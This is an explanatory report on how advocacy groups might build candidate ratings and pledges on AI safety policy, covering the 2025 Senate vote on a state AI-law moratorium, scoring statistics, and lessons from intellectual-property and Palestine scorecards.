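# Designing candidate ratings and pledges on AI safety policy

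## Ratings, pledges and the problem of scoring AI policy

Interest groups in the United States have rated politicians for most of a century. A group concerned with taxes or civil liberties, for example, grades or scores each member of Congress on their record on that issue and publishes the results. Some groups also ask candidates to sign a pledge before the election. Since about 2024, groups that want stronger AI safety policy (laws to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones) have begun to use both methods.

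Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates. Those with an interest in AI also spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Voters were hearing about candidates and AI from several sources. A rating is useful to them only if it adds information beyond the party label, and a signed pledge only if it affects what the winner later does.

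### Scorecards, voter guides, endorsements and pledges

A scorecard is a published table that grades or scores each politician on one subject, using stated evidence. The evidence is usually roll calls, which are votes that record each legislator's choice by name. The written rules for turning the evidence into a grade are called the rubric. Scorecards inform voters, but most groups that publish them also want to influence politicians. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union's *Congressional Scorecard Details Pro- and Anti-Civil Liberties Votes in Congress Since 2025* (2026) promises recognition for lawmakers who defend civil rights and complaints from constituents for those who do not.

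A voter guide has to cover challengers, who have no record in the office they seek. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, published a guide for the 2026 midterms that leaves the rating to the reader. It has five questions to put to any candidate, with sketches of likely replies in three colours. Green means the candidate understands the problem and has workable solutions, yellow means they are broadly aware of it but may have no grasp of solutions, and red means they dismiss it. The guide includes a sensible caution that a candidate for mayor may know a lot about local effects of AI and little about federal regulation.

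A group that endorses a candidate tells people whom to support, and often spends money to help that candidate win. Endorsements are mainly used to reward allies. They need no rubric, and the group can weigh anything it likes, including who is likely to win. But an endorsement that looks like a score can mislead people about how a legislator voted. *More Than a Score* (Charnock, 2018) describes an early case. In March 1938 Labor's Non-Partisan League, a union group, published a table of votes in Congress. In July it announced grades, "A" for legislators it supported and "D" for those it opposed. Some "A" legislators had voted the League's way only six times out of twelve, while some "D" legislators had done so seven times. The grades were based largely on one bill, on wages and hours, but also took account of committee posts and electoral vulnerability.

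A pledge is a public, signed promise by a candidate to act or vote in a stated way if elected. The best-known American example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which Americans for Tax Reform created in 1985 and which commits signers not to raise taxes. The group argues that candidates often make this promise aloud and then break it, and that a written promise is harder to abandon. It counts 44 signers for the Senate, 194 for the House and 17 among governors, and it lists candidates who hold no office alongside those who do. Enforcement is political. In *Pledge Signers*, the group undertakes to work with constituents to hold signers to their word.

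Signing a group's pledge does not earn its endorsement. ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, asks candidates to pledge support for cancer research funding and access to care, and treats their responses as a public record of where they stand. It does not endorse or oppose candidates. The distinction also matters legally, because US law limits what charities may publish about candidates. AI campaigners now have their own pledge, the AI Pact.

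### From votes to a percentage

A conventional scorecard reports how often each legislator took the group's preferred side on a set of votes the group selected. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, which scores state legislators, divides the number of votes that matched its position by the number of scored votes in which the legislator took part, so absences do not affect the score. A legislator who was present for six of seven scored votes and took the preferred side on three gets 50 percent. If the group counted the absence as a wrong vote, the same legislator would get 43 percent.

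Many groups give some votes more weight than others. The Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, publishes a score from 0 to 100 that its foundation computes. Under its *2025 Scorecard Methodology*, each vote carries points according to its importance. If three votes are worth 10, 5 and 5 points, a member who takes the preferred side on only the two lesser ones gets 50, where an unweighted count would give 67. The Club also keeps a lifetime score, the simple average of a member's yearly scores, and gives an award only to members who reach 90 on both the yearly and lifetime scores.

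Most of the judgement goes into picking the votes. For 2025 the foundation reviewed every floor vote and chose 19 of 362 in the House and 17 of 659 in the Senate. Where it can, the Club warns members before an important vote that it may be scored, so the score puts pressure on members beforehand as well as recording how they voted. But the foundation reserves the right to score votes on which the Club gave no warning.

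The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, makes these choices differently. Experts from more than 20 organisations select the votes it scores, according to LCV's *Methodology*. The group still has to decide how much each vote should count. Its *2025 Scorecard Report* explains that it counted the passage of one large budget bill twice because it judged the bill so damaging. This choice is defensible and the group discloses it, but it shows how much a percentage score depends on decisions that readers can't see from the score alone.

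Kisaalita's dissertation, *Pick Your Poison* (2020), studied how three interest groups chose which votes to use in rating legislators over more than thirty years, and found that their choices reflected their political motives. It also found that a small set of votes does not necessarily misrepresent where legislators stand, though certain kinds of votes can change the results considerably. A short list is therefore acceptable if the votes on it are chosen carefully.

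The ACLU's list for 2025 had only 12 items in the House and 7 in the Senate. One of the Senate items was an amendment to strike a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. With equal weights and full attendance, each Senate item is worth about 14 points out of 100. Senators passed the AI amendment by 99 to 1, so those 14 points distinguished one senator from the rest but did not help voters compare the other 99.

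### What the camps want from Congress

Before a group can mark the preferred side of a vote, it has to decide which policies it supports. AI safety advocates share a common core of policies, and *Our Priorities*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a fairly typical list. ARI wants developers to test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. It also wants reporting requirements for the largest models, a voluntary database of incidents, clear liability for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and protection for whistleblowers at companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws that single out such models often use a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation such as 10^26 operations.

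Other groups think this falls far short. ControlAI asks lawmakers to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. PauseAI wants a treaty to halt the training of more powerful models worldwide, because it believes no country or company will stop for long while its rivals continue. In September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a similar proposal from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a bill to pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that people cannot fully control. Sanders argues, as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), that if the heads of the AI companies themselves acknowledge they are losing control of the technology, society should not let them advance it.

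The two programmes differ in more than degree. ARI also wants easier permits for data centers and an American lead at the frontier of AI, goals that are hard to reconcile with stopping development. The programmes rest on different beliefs about whether testing and reporting can keep very capable systems safe. A legislator who backs every testing bill but opposes a pause could get top marks from one pro-safety group and a failing grade from another, even if neither group makes a mistake.

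Pro-safety groups also disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. State legislators have introduced well over 1,000 AI bills, by the Center for Humane Technology's count, so a federal law that overrides them could remove more protection than it adds. ARI opposes preemption until strong federal safeguards exist. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, writing in Fortune (2026), worries that a fight over preemption will keep federal legislation the country needs from passing. When a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill in June 2026 with three years of preemption, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

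The rival camp wants a light national framework. Its fullest official statement is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls on Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House regards as inherently interstate and tied to national security. They would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, and control over zoning and their own use of AI. There is a serious case for this approach, since a company that offers one model nationwide may face dozens of conflicting rulebooks. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* argues that the resulting confusion and cost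 threaten American leadership in AI.

Both camps have super PACs. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs candidates who favour a single set of national rules. Public First Action, the advocacy group behind the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. It received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. According to a spokesman cited in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), that money is restricted to public education. The two sides are closer than their adverts suggest. CNBC found that both accept some guardrails, especially for children, and Public First Action's head, Brad Carson, calls preemption natural if Washington produces a comprehensive federal approach.

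A crude rubric would miss the difference. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that all three had said AI needs regulation. A scorecard that gave a point for "supports regulating AI" would have given all three that point.

### Four difficulties

The most obvious obstacle is the shortage of roll calls. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but a bill that never reaches the floor produces no floor vote to score. The Club for Growth could discard 985 votes and still have 36 left, while a group rating Congress on AI safety has very few to begin with.

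Business lobbyists have faced a milder form of this problem. Wilson (2019), then at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, explained that the Chamber had stopped scoring members of Congress on votes alone because ordinary members often cannot control whether a bill comes up for a vote. Votes made up 80 percent of the new score. Another 10 percent depended on whether members cosponsored bills the Chamber endorsed (formally adding their names to a colleague's bill) and declined to sponsor bills it opposed. The last 10 percent rewarded cosponsoring bills from the other party.

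Challengers have neither voted nor cosponsored anything in the office they want, so a rater can only use what they say. The Center for AI Policy read campaign websites in 2024, and in its *Campaign AI Scorecard* a red light meant that the site did not mention AI. This measures salience, which is how much attention a politician gives a subject, whatever position they take. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes a questionnaire that Public First Action gives to federal and state candidates, with topics from transparency and whistleblowers to the balance between federal and state power. The candidates who fill it in know that the group is tied to PACs with money to spend.

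That gives them a reason to write what the group wants to read, and incumbents face the same temptation. The Chamber gave members credit for working across party lines when they signed on to any bill from the other party that it did not formally oppose, so they could raise that part of their score by signing harmless ones. Groups' own incentives can also lead to partisan capture, where a rating mostly reflects party membership or serves one party's campaign. Charnock's archival research found that two groups which popularised percentage scores in the mid-twentieth century, one liberal and one conservative, used them to steer campaign resources towards favoured legislators, mostly in their preferred party, and to discourage ideological outliers. The groups wanted to pull the parties apart, and political scientists later used the same scores to measure how far apart the parties had moved.

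Vote Smart's *Rating Group* still warns that some groups choose votes that favour one party, but a lopsided result does not prove that a group did so. According to ACLU of New Jersey's *How Your Elected Officials Are Voting on Key Legislation* (2026), only ten Republicans in Congress voted with the ACLU at least a quarter of the time in 2025, and the simplest explanation is that Republicans disagree with the ACLU. Still, a voter who knows a member's party learns little more from such a score. Positions on AI have so far been harder to predict from party. Both super PAC networks run one arm for each party, which would make little sense if party already determined a candidate's position.

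AI policy also changes quickly. The White House published its framework in March 2026, and the House draft with three years of preemption followed in June. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that by September lawmakers were more broadly willing to regulate AI development. Sanders was proposing a ban by then, and in November Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A rubric written in January would have missed much of this, and a candidate's statement from 2024 might describe a view the candidate has since dropped. Pledges are even more likely to become outdated, since they are meant to last a whole term. The tax pledge has survived for four decades partly because a tax increase is still easy to recognise. A promise to regulate every model above a certain compute threshold could miss the dangerous ones within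 a couple of years if developers learn to build them with less computation.

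## The 99 to 1 Senate vote and the shortage of roll calls

On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The question was narrow, every senator voted, and the outcome mattered, but a group rating Congress on AI can't reliably use the vote to tell the moratorium's supporters from its opponents. Senator Ted Cruz, who had spent weeks fighting for the moratorium, voted to remove it along with the Democrats who had fought against it.

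### How the moratorium reached the Senate floor

House Republicans had put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package that also covered taxes, energy and border security. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, late changes to the text applied the moratorium to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, but exempted laws that carried criminal penalties. The House passed the whole package 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, without a separate floor vote on the AI clause.

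At least one of the 215, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, did not know the clause was there. She said at a hearing in June that she thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, MeriTalk reported. She also called the clause a "dirty trick" and warned that it could sink the bill when it came back to the House, according to The Daily Signal's *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*.

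The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mostly concern non-budget matters out of this kind of budget bill, so Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for additional federal broadband funding. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents.

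Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the clause would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It also exempted some state laws, including ones on artists' voices and online child safety, if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Blackburn then withdrew her support. With Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins, she offered an amendment to strike the whole clause.

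The Senate took the 99 to 1 vote during an all-night run of amendment votes. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged voting under way at 4:09 a.m. and the result at 4:24. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The Senate then passed the budget bill without the moratorium by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House approved that version on July 3 by 218 to 214.

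### Why neither vote shows what a member thinks about AI

The House voted on the moratorium as one clause of a Republican tax bill, so members who disliked the clause could not record that without voting against the whole bill. A group that treated this as a vote on AI would have counted Greene as a supporter of the moratorium and credited every Democrat with defending state AI laws, although Democrats had many other reasons to oppose the bill.

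The Senate vote avoided this problem but came too late to reveal much. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans for a majority, and two Republicans were already sponsoring the amendment. By the time of the vote, a Republican who liked the moratorium had little to gain from defending it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) noted that White House technology advisers had backed the moratorium and that Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority. It's hard to believe that Tillis was the only senator who agreed with them. Voters would have learned more from knowing which Republicans publicly opposed the moratorium first, while it could still pass, but the roll call doesn't record that.

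Even the amendment's sponsors were open to federal preemption. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* quotes Blackburn as saying that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on a new federal framework. A senator could therefore have voted to strike the moratorium out of support for strong state laws, support for a federal law that replaced them, or simply a wish to vote with the majority.

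A scorecard based only on this vote would give both Cruz and Markey 100 percent. They have since introduced very different bills, both listed in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Cruz's bill would set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test AI products with relief from some federal rules. Markey's would deny funding to an executive order that aims to replace state AI laws with a national framework.

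### Measuring the information in a vote

Information theory can put a number on how little a lopsided vote reveals. Suppose someone knows the tally and has to guess how one senator, picked at random, voted. If p is the share who voted yes, the average uncertainty that the full roll call removes is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question on which both answers were equally likely. An evenly split vote gives one bit per member. A 99 to 1 vote gives about 0.08 bits per member, because a guess of "yes" would nearly always have been right. A group would need about a dozen such votes to learn as much as it would from one even split, assuming the votes were unrelated to each other.

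Looking for close votes would not necessarily help, because a close vote may reveal only each senator's party. Thirteen minutes after announcing the AI result, the Senate rejected an amendment on wind and solar power by 47 to 53. That vote carries almost exactly one bit by the formula, but the press gallery's log describes it as a party-line vote, so anyone who knew the senators' parties could have predicted the whole roll call.

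For a voter guide, the useful figure is the uncertainty about a member's vote that remains once the member's party is known. A group can calculate it by applying the formula within each party and averaging the results, weighted by the number of members. Suppose a chamber has two parties of 50, and one votes 50 to 0 for a bill while the other splits 10 to 40. The overall tally of 60 to 40 carries 0.97 bits. For someone who already knows each member's party, the vote adds no information about members of the first party and 0.72 bits about each member of the second, for an average of 0.36. The calculation takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, and any group that says its ratings are nonpartisan should do it before settling on its list.

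### The other roll calls of 2025 and 2026

The most relevant floor votes with published tallies, up to mid-September 2026, make a short table.

| Floor vote | Tally | Bits per member | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, April 2025: Take It Down Act | 409–2 | 0.04 | Sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes |
| House, May 2025: budget bill with the moratorium | 215–214 | 1.00 | Taxes, energy, the border and state AI laws |
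| Senate, July 2025: amendment to strike the moratorium | 99–1 | 0.08 | State AI laws |
| House, January 2026: Remote Access Security Act | 369–22 | 0.31 | Export controls on the remote use of technology such as AI chips |
| House, June 2026: KIDS Act | 267–117 | 0.89 | Children's safety online, with a section on chatbots |

None of these votes was about testing frontier models or preventing a catastrophe. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours. It addresses a real harm, but a vote for it is very little evidence of whether a member would regulate the companies that train the largest models.

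The chip vote comes closer, since controlling who can use advanced chips affects who can build advanced AI. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, such as when a foreign company rents computing power over the internet without importing a chip. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the 22 members who voted no. All were Republicans, so the vote didn't distinguish one Democrat from another. It is also unclear whether the 22 were thinking about chips. Eight minutes later the House voted on extending trade preferences for African countries, and 20 of the 22 voted against that too. A general suspicion of bills like these would explain both votes at least as well as a considered view on AI exports.

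On paper, the vote on the KIDS Act separated members best. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026), an entry in a database of roll calls, summarises the bill: age checks for pornography sites, parental controls on social media and video games, and a rule that chatbots must tell minors they are talking to an AI and point them to crisis hotlines. The chatbot rule is a small part of the bill. *Rep. Roy Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Rep. Roy's office, explains one of the no votes with reasons related to parents and families.

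The bill's history also shows how members' votes can change when their opinions don't. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that the bill passed committee 28 to 24 in March 2026, with every Democrat opposed, partly because of its preemption language. In June the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat announced a deal, according to The Washington Times (2026), and a week later the bill passed the House with bipartisan support. A Democrat who voted no in March and yes in June may have held the same view throughout but voted on a different text.

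Steptoe's tracker shows that the House passed other AI bills in this period, but most were modest. Four would help small businesses use AI or require the Small Business Administration to report on its own use of AI. Another, passed in November 2025, would require annual assessments of how terrorists might use generative AI. That bill is closer to the concerns of safety groups, but it places no duties on developers.

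As of the tracker's August 2026 edition, neither chamber had passed the bills that safety groups would most like to score. One would make developers of advanced AI take part in a federal evaluation programme, and another would require them to be able to shut their systems down. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would require outside audits and let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It was still waiting for a committee vote in late August (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor.

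Some bills pass or fail without a roll call. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make and spread them. In June 2024 its sponsor, Dick Durbin, tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if nobody objects. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked it by objecting, Axios reported. In January 2026 nobody objected, and the Senate passed a new version. Voters learned from the two attempts that Lummis had opposed the bill, but not whether other senators also opposed it and left the objection to her.

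House procedure helps explain the tallies. The Take It Down Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the KIDS Act all passed under suspension of the rules, a fast track that bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Leaders use it mainly for bills they expect to pass easily, so the votes tend to be lopsided. Other important bills usually reach the House floor on terms set by the majority party, whose leaders have little reason to schedule votes that split their own members, even though a rater needs those votes most.

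### What a score from four votes is worth

Suppose a group scores whatever votes it can find. A member who takes the preferred side on three votes out of four gets 75 percent. If those four votes were a random sample of the many AI votes the member could have faced, the standard error (roughly, how far the score is likely to be from the member's true rate) would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of votes. That is about 22 points for four votes, and about 10 for twenty votes with the same score. A 25-point gap between two members who each cast four votes reflects a single vote, which is too little to treat as a real difference.

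The true error is probably larger, because the formula assumes that votes are independent, and they aren't. Members follow their party leaders, repeat their own earlier positions and vote several times on parts of the same bill. If the average correlation between votes is r, then n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a mild correlation of 0.2, twenty votes are equivalent to about four, and the standard error rises back to about 21 points. Adding votes on five more amendments to the same bill therefore makes a scorecard only slightly more accurate.

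Pulling every score towards 50 percent can stop small samples from producing extreme grades. A simple version replaces k/n, the share of a member's votes on the preferred side, with (k + 2)/(n + 4), which is the same as adding two votes on each side. A member with 2 preferred votes out of 2 then gets 67 percent, while one with 20 out of 20 gets 92 percent because the longer perfect record is stronger grounds for a high grade.

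The adjustment has limits. If the 99 to 1 vote were the only item, 99 senators would get 60 percent and Tillis would get 40, which is less dramatic than 100 and 0 but no more informative. A member with no votes would get 50, which readers would mistake for a moderate record. It would be a mistake for a voter guide to pull each score towards the average for the member's party, because members with the shortest records would get grades that mostly repeated their party label. Some statisticians would prefer that method, since party helps predict votes.

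### Why groups pick close votes, and what it does to the scores

Groups have usually left lopsided votes out of their ratings. Linda Fowler's *How Interest Groups Select Issues for Rating Voting Records of Members of the U.S. Congress* (1982) found that groups favoured votes that separated friends from enemies, which made Congress look more divided than its full voting record would.

James Snyder's *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992) explains how this happens with a spatial model, which places legislators along a line according to their views. Each vote divides the line at some point, with supporters on one side and opponents on the other. If a group picks only close votes, the dividing points bunch together near the middle. Legislators on either side of the bunch then get perfect scores or zeros, even if many are moderates.

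A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. If legislators are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100 and scored on five votes that divide the line at 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55, everyone below 45 gets zero and everyone above 55 gets 100 percent, so nine in ten look like extremists. If the same legislators are scored on votes that divide the line at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, only two in ten get a zero or a perfect score, and the rest get 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent.

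A vote that divides the line at 10 is lopsided, but it identifies the people at the far end, so a good list needs a few like it. Kisaalita's finding that a short list can still place legislators fairly makes sense if the votes on it divide members at different points. For AI safety, a well-spread list might include votes on funding a federal testing centre, on mandatory incident reports, on a power to suspend dangerous models and on a pause in development. Each would probably lose some of the members who backed the one before. Congress has not held floor votes on anything like this series, so a group can't build such a list from existing votes.

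### Committee votes, advance notice and blank grades

Committee votes on AI provide some further evidence, but they have mostly been lopsided, like those on the floor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect smuggling, by 42 to 0, according to Rep. Huizenga's office's *UNANIMOUS*. The same committee approved another bill against chip smuggling by 43 to 1, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The committee vote on the KIDS Act, however, split along party lines. Committee votes also cover few members. Only 52, about an eighth of the House, voted on the KIDS Act in committee, so a group that included such votes in a general score would be comparing those members with colleagues who never had the chance to vote.

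Votes on committee amendments are more promising because they can isolate one disputed idea. Kelley reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to amend the FRONTIER Act to add requirements on containing AI models. A recorded vote on that amendment would probably reveal more about members' views than a vote on the finished bill, which they might support for many reasons. For committee members, a group could publish such votes beside the main score.

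Procedural votes on the floor are less useful. In the House, the vote on the terms of debate usually tests party loyalty, so scoring it would introduce the partisanship a careful group tries to avoid. Even a vote against suspending the rules is ambiguous, because the member may like the bill but want the chance to amend it. Groups can get better evidence by asking allies in Congress to force roll calls. In January 2026, according to the Congressional Record, a member demanded a recorded vote on a Haiti trade bill after the chair had judged that it passed by voice. Senators can force votes on narrow amendments during an all-night budget session, which is how the AI amendment got its roll call. Forcing a vote works only when a suitable bill is already on the floor.

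Announcing scored votes beforehand, as the Club for Growth does, would help with bills that package many provisions together. Had a safety group told every House member in May 2025 that it would count a vote for the budget bill as a vote for the moratorium, Greene would have known about the clause. Members would still have weighed the moratorium against tax cuts, but knowingly. Advance notice also protects the group from the suspicion that it chose its list after seeing how its friends voted.

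Giving notice is harder when the text keeps changing. The Senate's five-year compromise collapsed shortly before the vote, and a warning about it would have been useless by 4 a.m. A group can instead announce a principle early, for example that it will score any vote to block state AI laws without a federal safety standard in their place, and then confirm which votes qualify as they come up. If notice leads members to change their votes, though, voters learn less from the roll call about what those members believe. A group should accept that if it mainly wants to win votes, but if it mainly wants to inform voters, it should record what members said before the notice went out.

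When the evidence is too thin, the group can decline to give a grade. It might require at least five votes that dealt with AI separately, and in which the losing side had at least a tenth of the votes. Under that rule, no senator would qualify on the votes in the table, and House members would have at most one usable vote, on the KIDS Act. Every member would be marked "insufficient record". That result is unattractive to publish, but it is accurate and more useful to readers than a percentage based on the 99 to 1 vote.

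The label should come with a reason, since a member who never got a vote is in a different position from one who missed it. Greg Casar, who joined Sanders in proposing a pause on more powerful AI, was among the 39 members who did not vote on the Remote Access Security Act. A rubric that treated absence as opposition would lower his grade on AI, which no group in favour of a pause could want. Blank grades are lenient on members who are happy to avoid the subject. The leaders who decide what reaches the floor bear more of the responsibility, and a group can criticise them by name outside the scorecard. For everyone else, the group has to look at what members do when there is no vote, starting with the bills they cosponsor.

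## Scoring bills, letters and cosponsors: two scorecards from other fields

Members of Congress introduce many bills on AI but vote on few, and the same is true of some other subjects. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patents and copyrights, found only eleven votes on intellectual property in both chambers from 2019 to 2023. Six were unanimous consent agreements or voice votes, not roll calls. Americans for Justice in Palestine Action (AJP Action), which advocates for Palestinian rights, had 23 House votes to score in 2024 but only 15 in the Senate. Both groups filled the gaps with cosponsorships, letters and public statements. They also published enough of their scoring rules for an AI safety group to learn from their mistakes.

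### C4IP's points for votes, bills and advocacy

C4IP's *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2024) gives the fullest account of the method, and C4IP (2026) still refers readers of the latest edition to it. Members earn points by voting, by sponsoring or cosponsoring bills, and by advocacy such as speeches and letters to federal agencies. C4IP first decides whether a bill is good, neutral or bad for intellectual property, then how important it is. A vote or cosponsorship that matches C4IP's position earns 1 point for a bill in the top category of importance, 0.75 in the middle one and 0.5 in the lowest. One that goes against C4IP's position loses the same amount.

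Sponsoring a bill counts double, so sponsoring an important one earns 2 points. C4IP also gives double points to cosponsors who sign before the bill is published. Major advocacy, such as an official letter to an agency or a detailed speech to a national audience, earns 1 point, and smaller advocacy earns half a point.

The third edition of C4IP's *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2026) covers four Congresses, starting with the one that opened in January 2019. C4IP gives more weight to the two most recent, but it didn't say how much more in its 2024 method, so readers can't use that method to reproduce a member's total. C4IP then turns the totals into letter grades, partly by comparing each member with the rest of Congress.

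Most members do badly. In 2024, nearly seven in ten got a C or C-, and seven members got an F. IPWatchdog's *Second C4IP Congressional Scorecard Finds Pro-Innovation Efforts Lacking Among Most DC Lawmakers* (2025) reported that more than half got a C or lower in 2025. In 2026, 342 of 531 members (64 percent) did. IPWatchdog's *Congress is Lagging on Innovation Policy; Americans Are Paying the Price* (2026) reported that the share with a B+ or better rose from 2 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026. Three Democrats and three Republicans got an A+ in 2026, a good sign that the rating doesn't just repeat party labels. One of the six was Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws.

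The middle grades are harder to interpret. In 2024, 59 senators had scores between 0 and 2.5, and C4IP acknowledged that these came almost entirely from unanimous consent votes, in which a bill passes because nobody objects. Of the 99 senators in the table, 58 got a plain B. Only one of the eight who joined in January 2023, after those votes, got a B or better, compared with 67 of the other 91. For many senators, a B meant little more than having been in office when those votes took place. KSL, a Utah news outlet, nevertheless reported that Mike Lee and Mitt Romney, who both had a B, had done more than nearly all their colleagues to protect American innovation.

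C4IP interprets a C or C- as limited interest. In the House, 213 members had no scored activity in 2023. Voters could easily take a C to mean a mediocre record, so a safety group would do better to mark such members "insufficient record".

The choice of bills matters here as much as the choice of votes in a conventional scorecard. A commenter on IPWatchdog's 2026 article complained that C4IP had counted more than 140 bills, some only loosely related to intellectual property, but had left out one that dealt directly with how patents are challenged. C4IP had also accidentally left out six bills, but correcting the error in May 2026 changed only two members' grades. Scoring many small items makes grades less sensitive to such omissions, though a group scoring a dozen AI bills could not count on this.

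The 2026 edition also covers patents and copyrights separately. C4IP considered 21 of the 35 patent bills harmful and 17 of the 24 copyright bills helpful, so a single grade could hide opposite trends. AI policy is at least as varied. For example, C4IP rewards support for the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses. Steptoe lists it among federal AI bills, but a safety group that gave members points for it would learn something about their sympathy for performers and very little about their views on testing frontier models.

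### AJP Action's percentage and its replacement

AJP Action's *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2024) graded only Democrats and the independents who caucus with them, because the group's preliminary research found almost no support for its position among Republicans. Each member's score was a weighted percentage based on four kinds of evidence. If the items within each category counted equally, each item had the following value.

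| Evidence | House items | House weight | Points per item | Senate items | Senate weight | Points per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor votes | 23 | 60% | 2.6 | 15 | 30% | 2 |
| Letters | 15 | 30% | 2 | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Statements | 2 | 5% | 2.5 | 2 | 40% | 20 |
| Bills to sponsor or cosponsor | 2 | 5% | 2.5 | 1 | 10% | 10 |

AJP Action had sensible reasons for scoring senators differently. Senators had voted on fewer relevant bills, and the group thought they chose their public words more carefully than House members did. But it based 40 percent of a senator's score on two statements, so each statement counted as much as ten votes. The group also applied a 20 percent curve to letters, because some offices never see a letter and some members hold back for tactical reasons.

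Only four House members got an A, while 195, or 91.5 percent of House Democrats, got an F. For the Senate, the findings give no senator a grade above D, but the same document's conclusion refers to four senators with a B. The web version, AJP Action's *Methodolgy*, starts the Senate's B at 79 percent instead of 75 and ends the C at 75, so a senator with 77 percent would get no grade. These are ordinary mistakes, but a politician with an F has good reason to look for them.

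AJP Action's *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2026) replaced the percentage score with a point total. A member gets 3 points for cosponsoring a bill the group supports, 2 for a vote and 1 for signing a letter, and loses the same amounts for actions against the group's position. The scorecard covers 17 pieces of legislation and 18 letters. Statements no longer count, and missed votes have no effect. Senators and House members earn points at the same rates, but the grade cut-offs differ by chamber.

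This edition also covers Republicans, which allows comparisons that readers of the 2024 edition could not make. Scores still differed greatly by party, with a median of +3 for House Democrats and −15 for House Republicans. But Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, got a B, and 36 House Democrats got an F. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, tied with two Republicans for the lowest score in the House. A safety group would have even less excuse for leaving out a party, since positions on AI are harder to predict from party.

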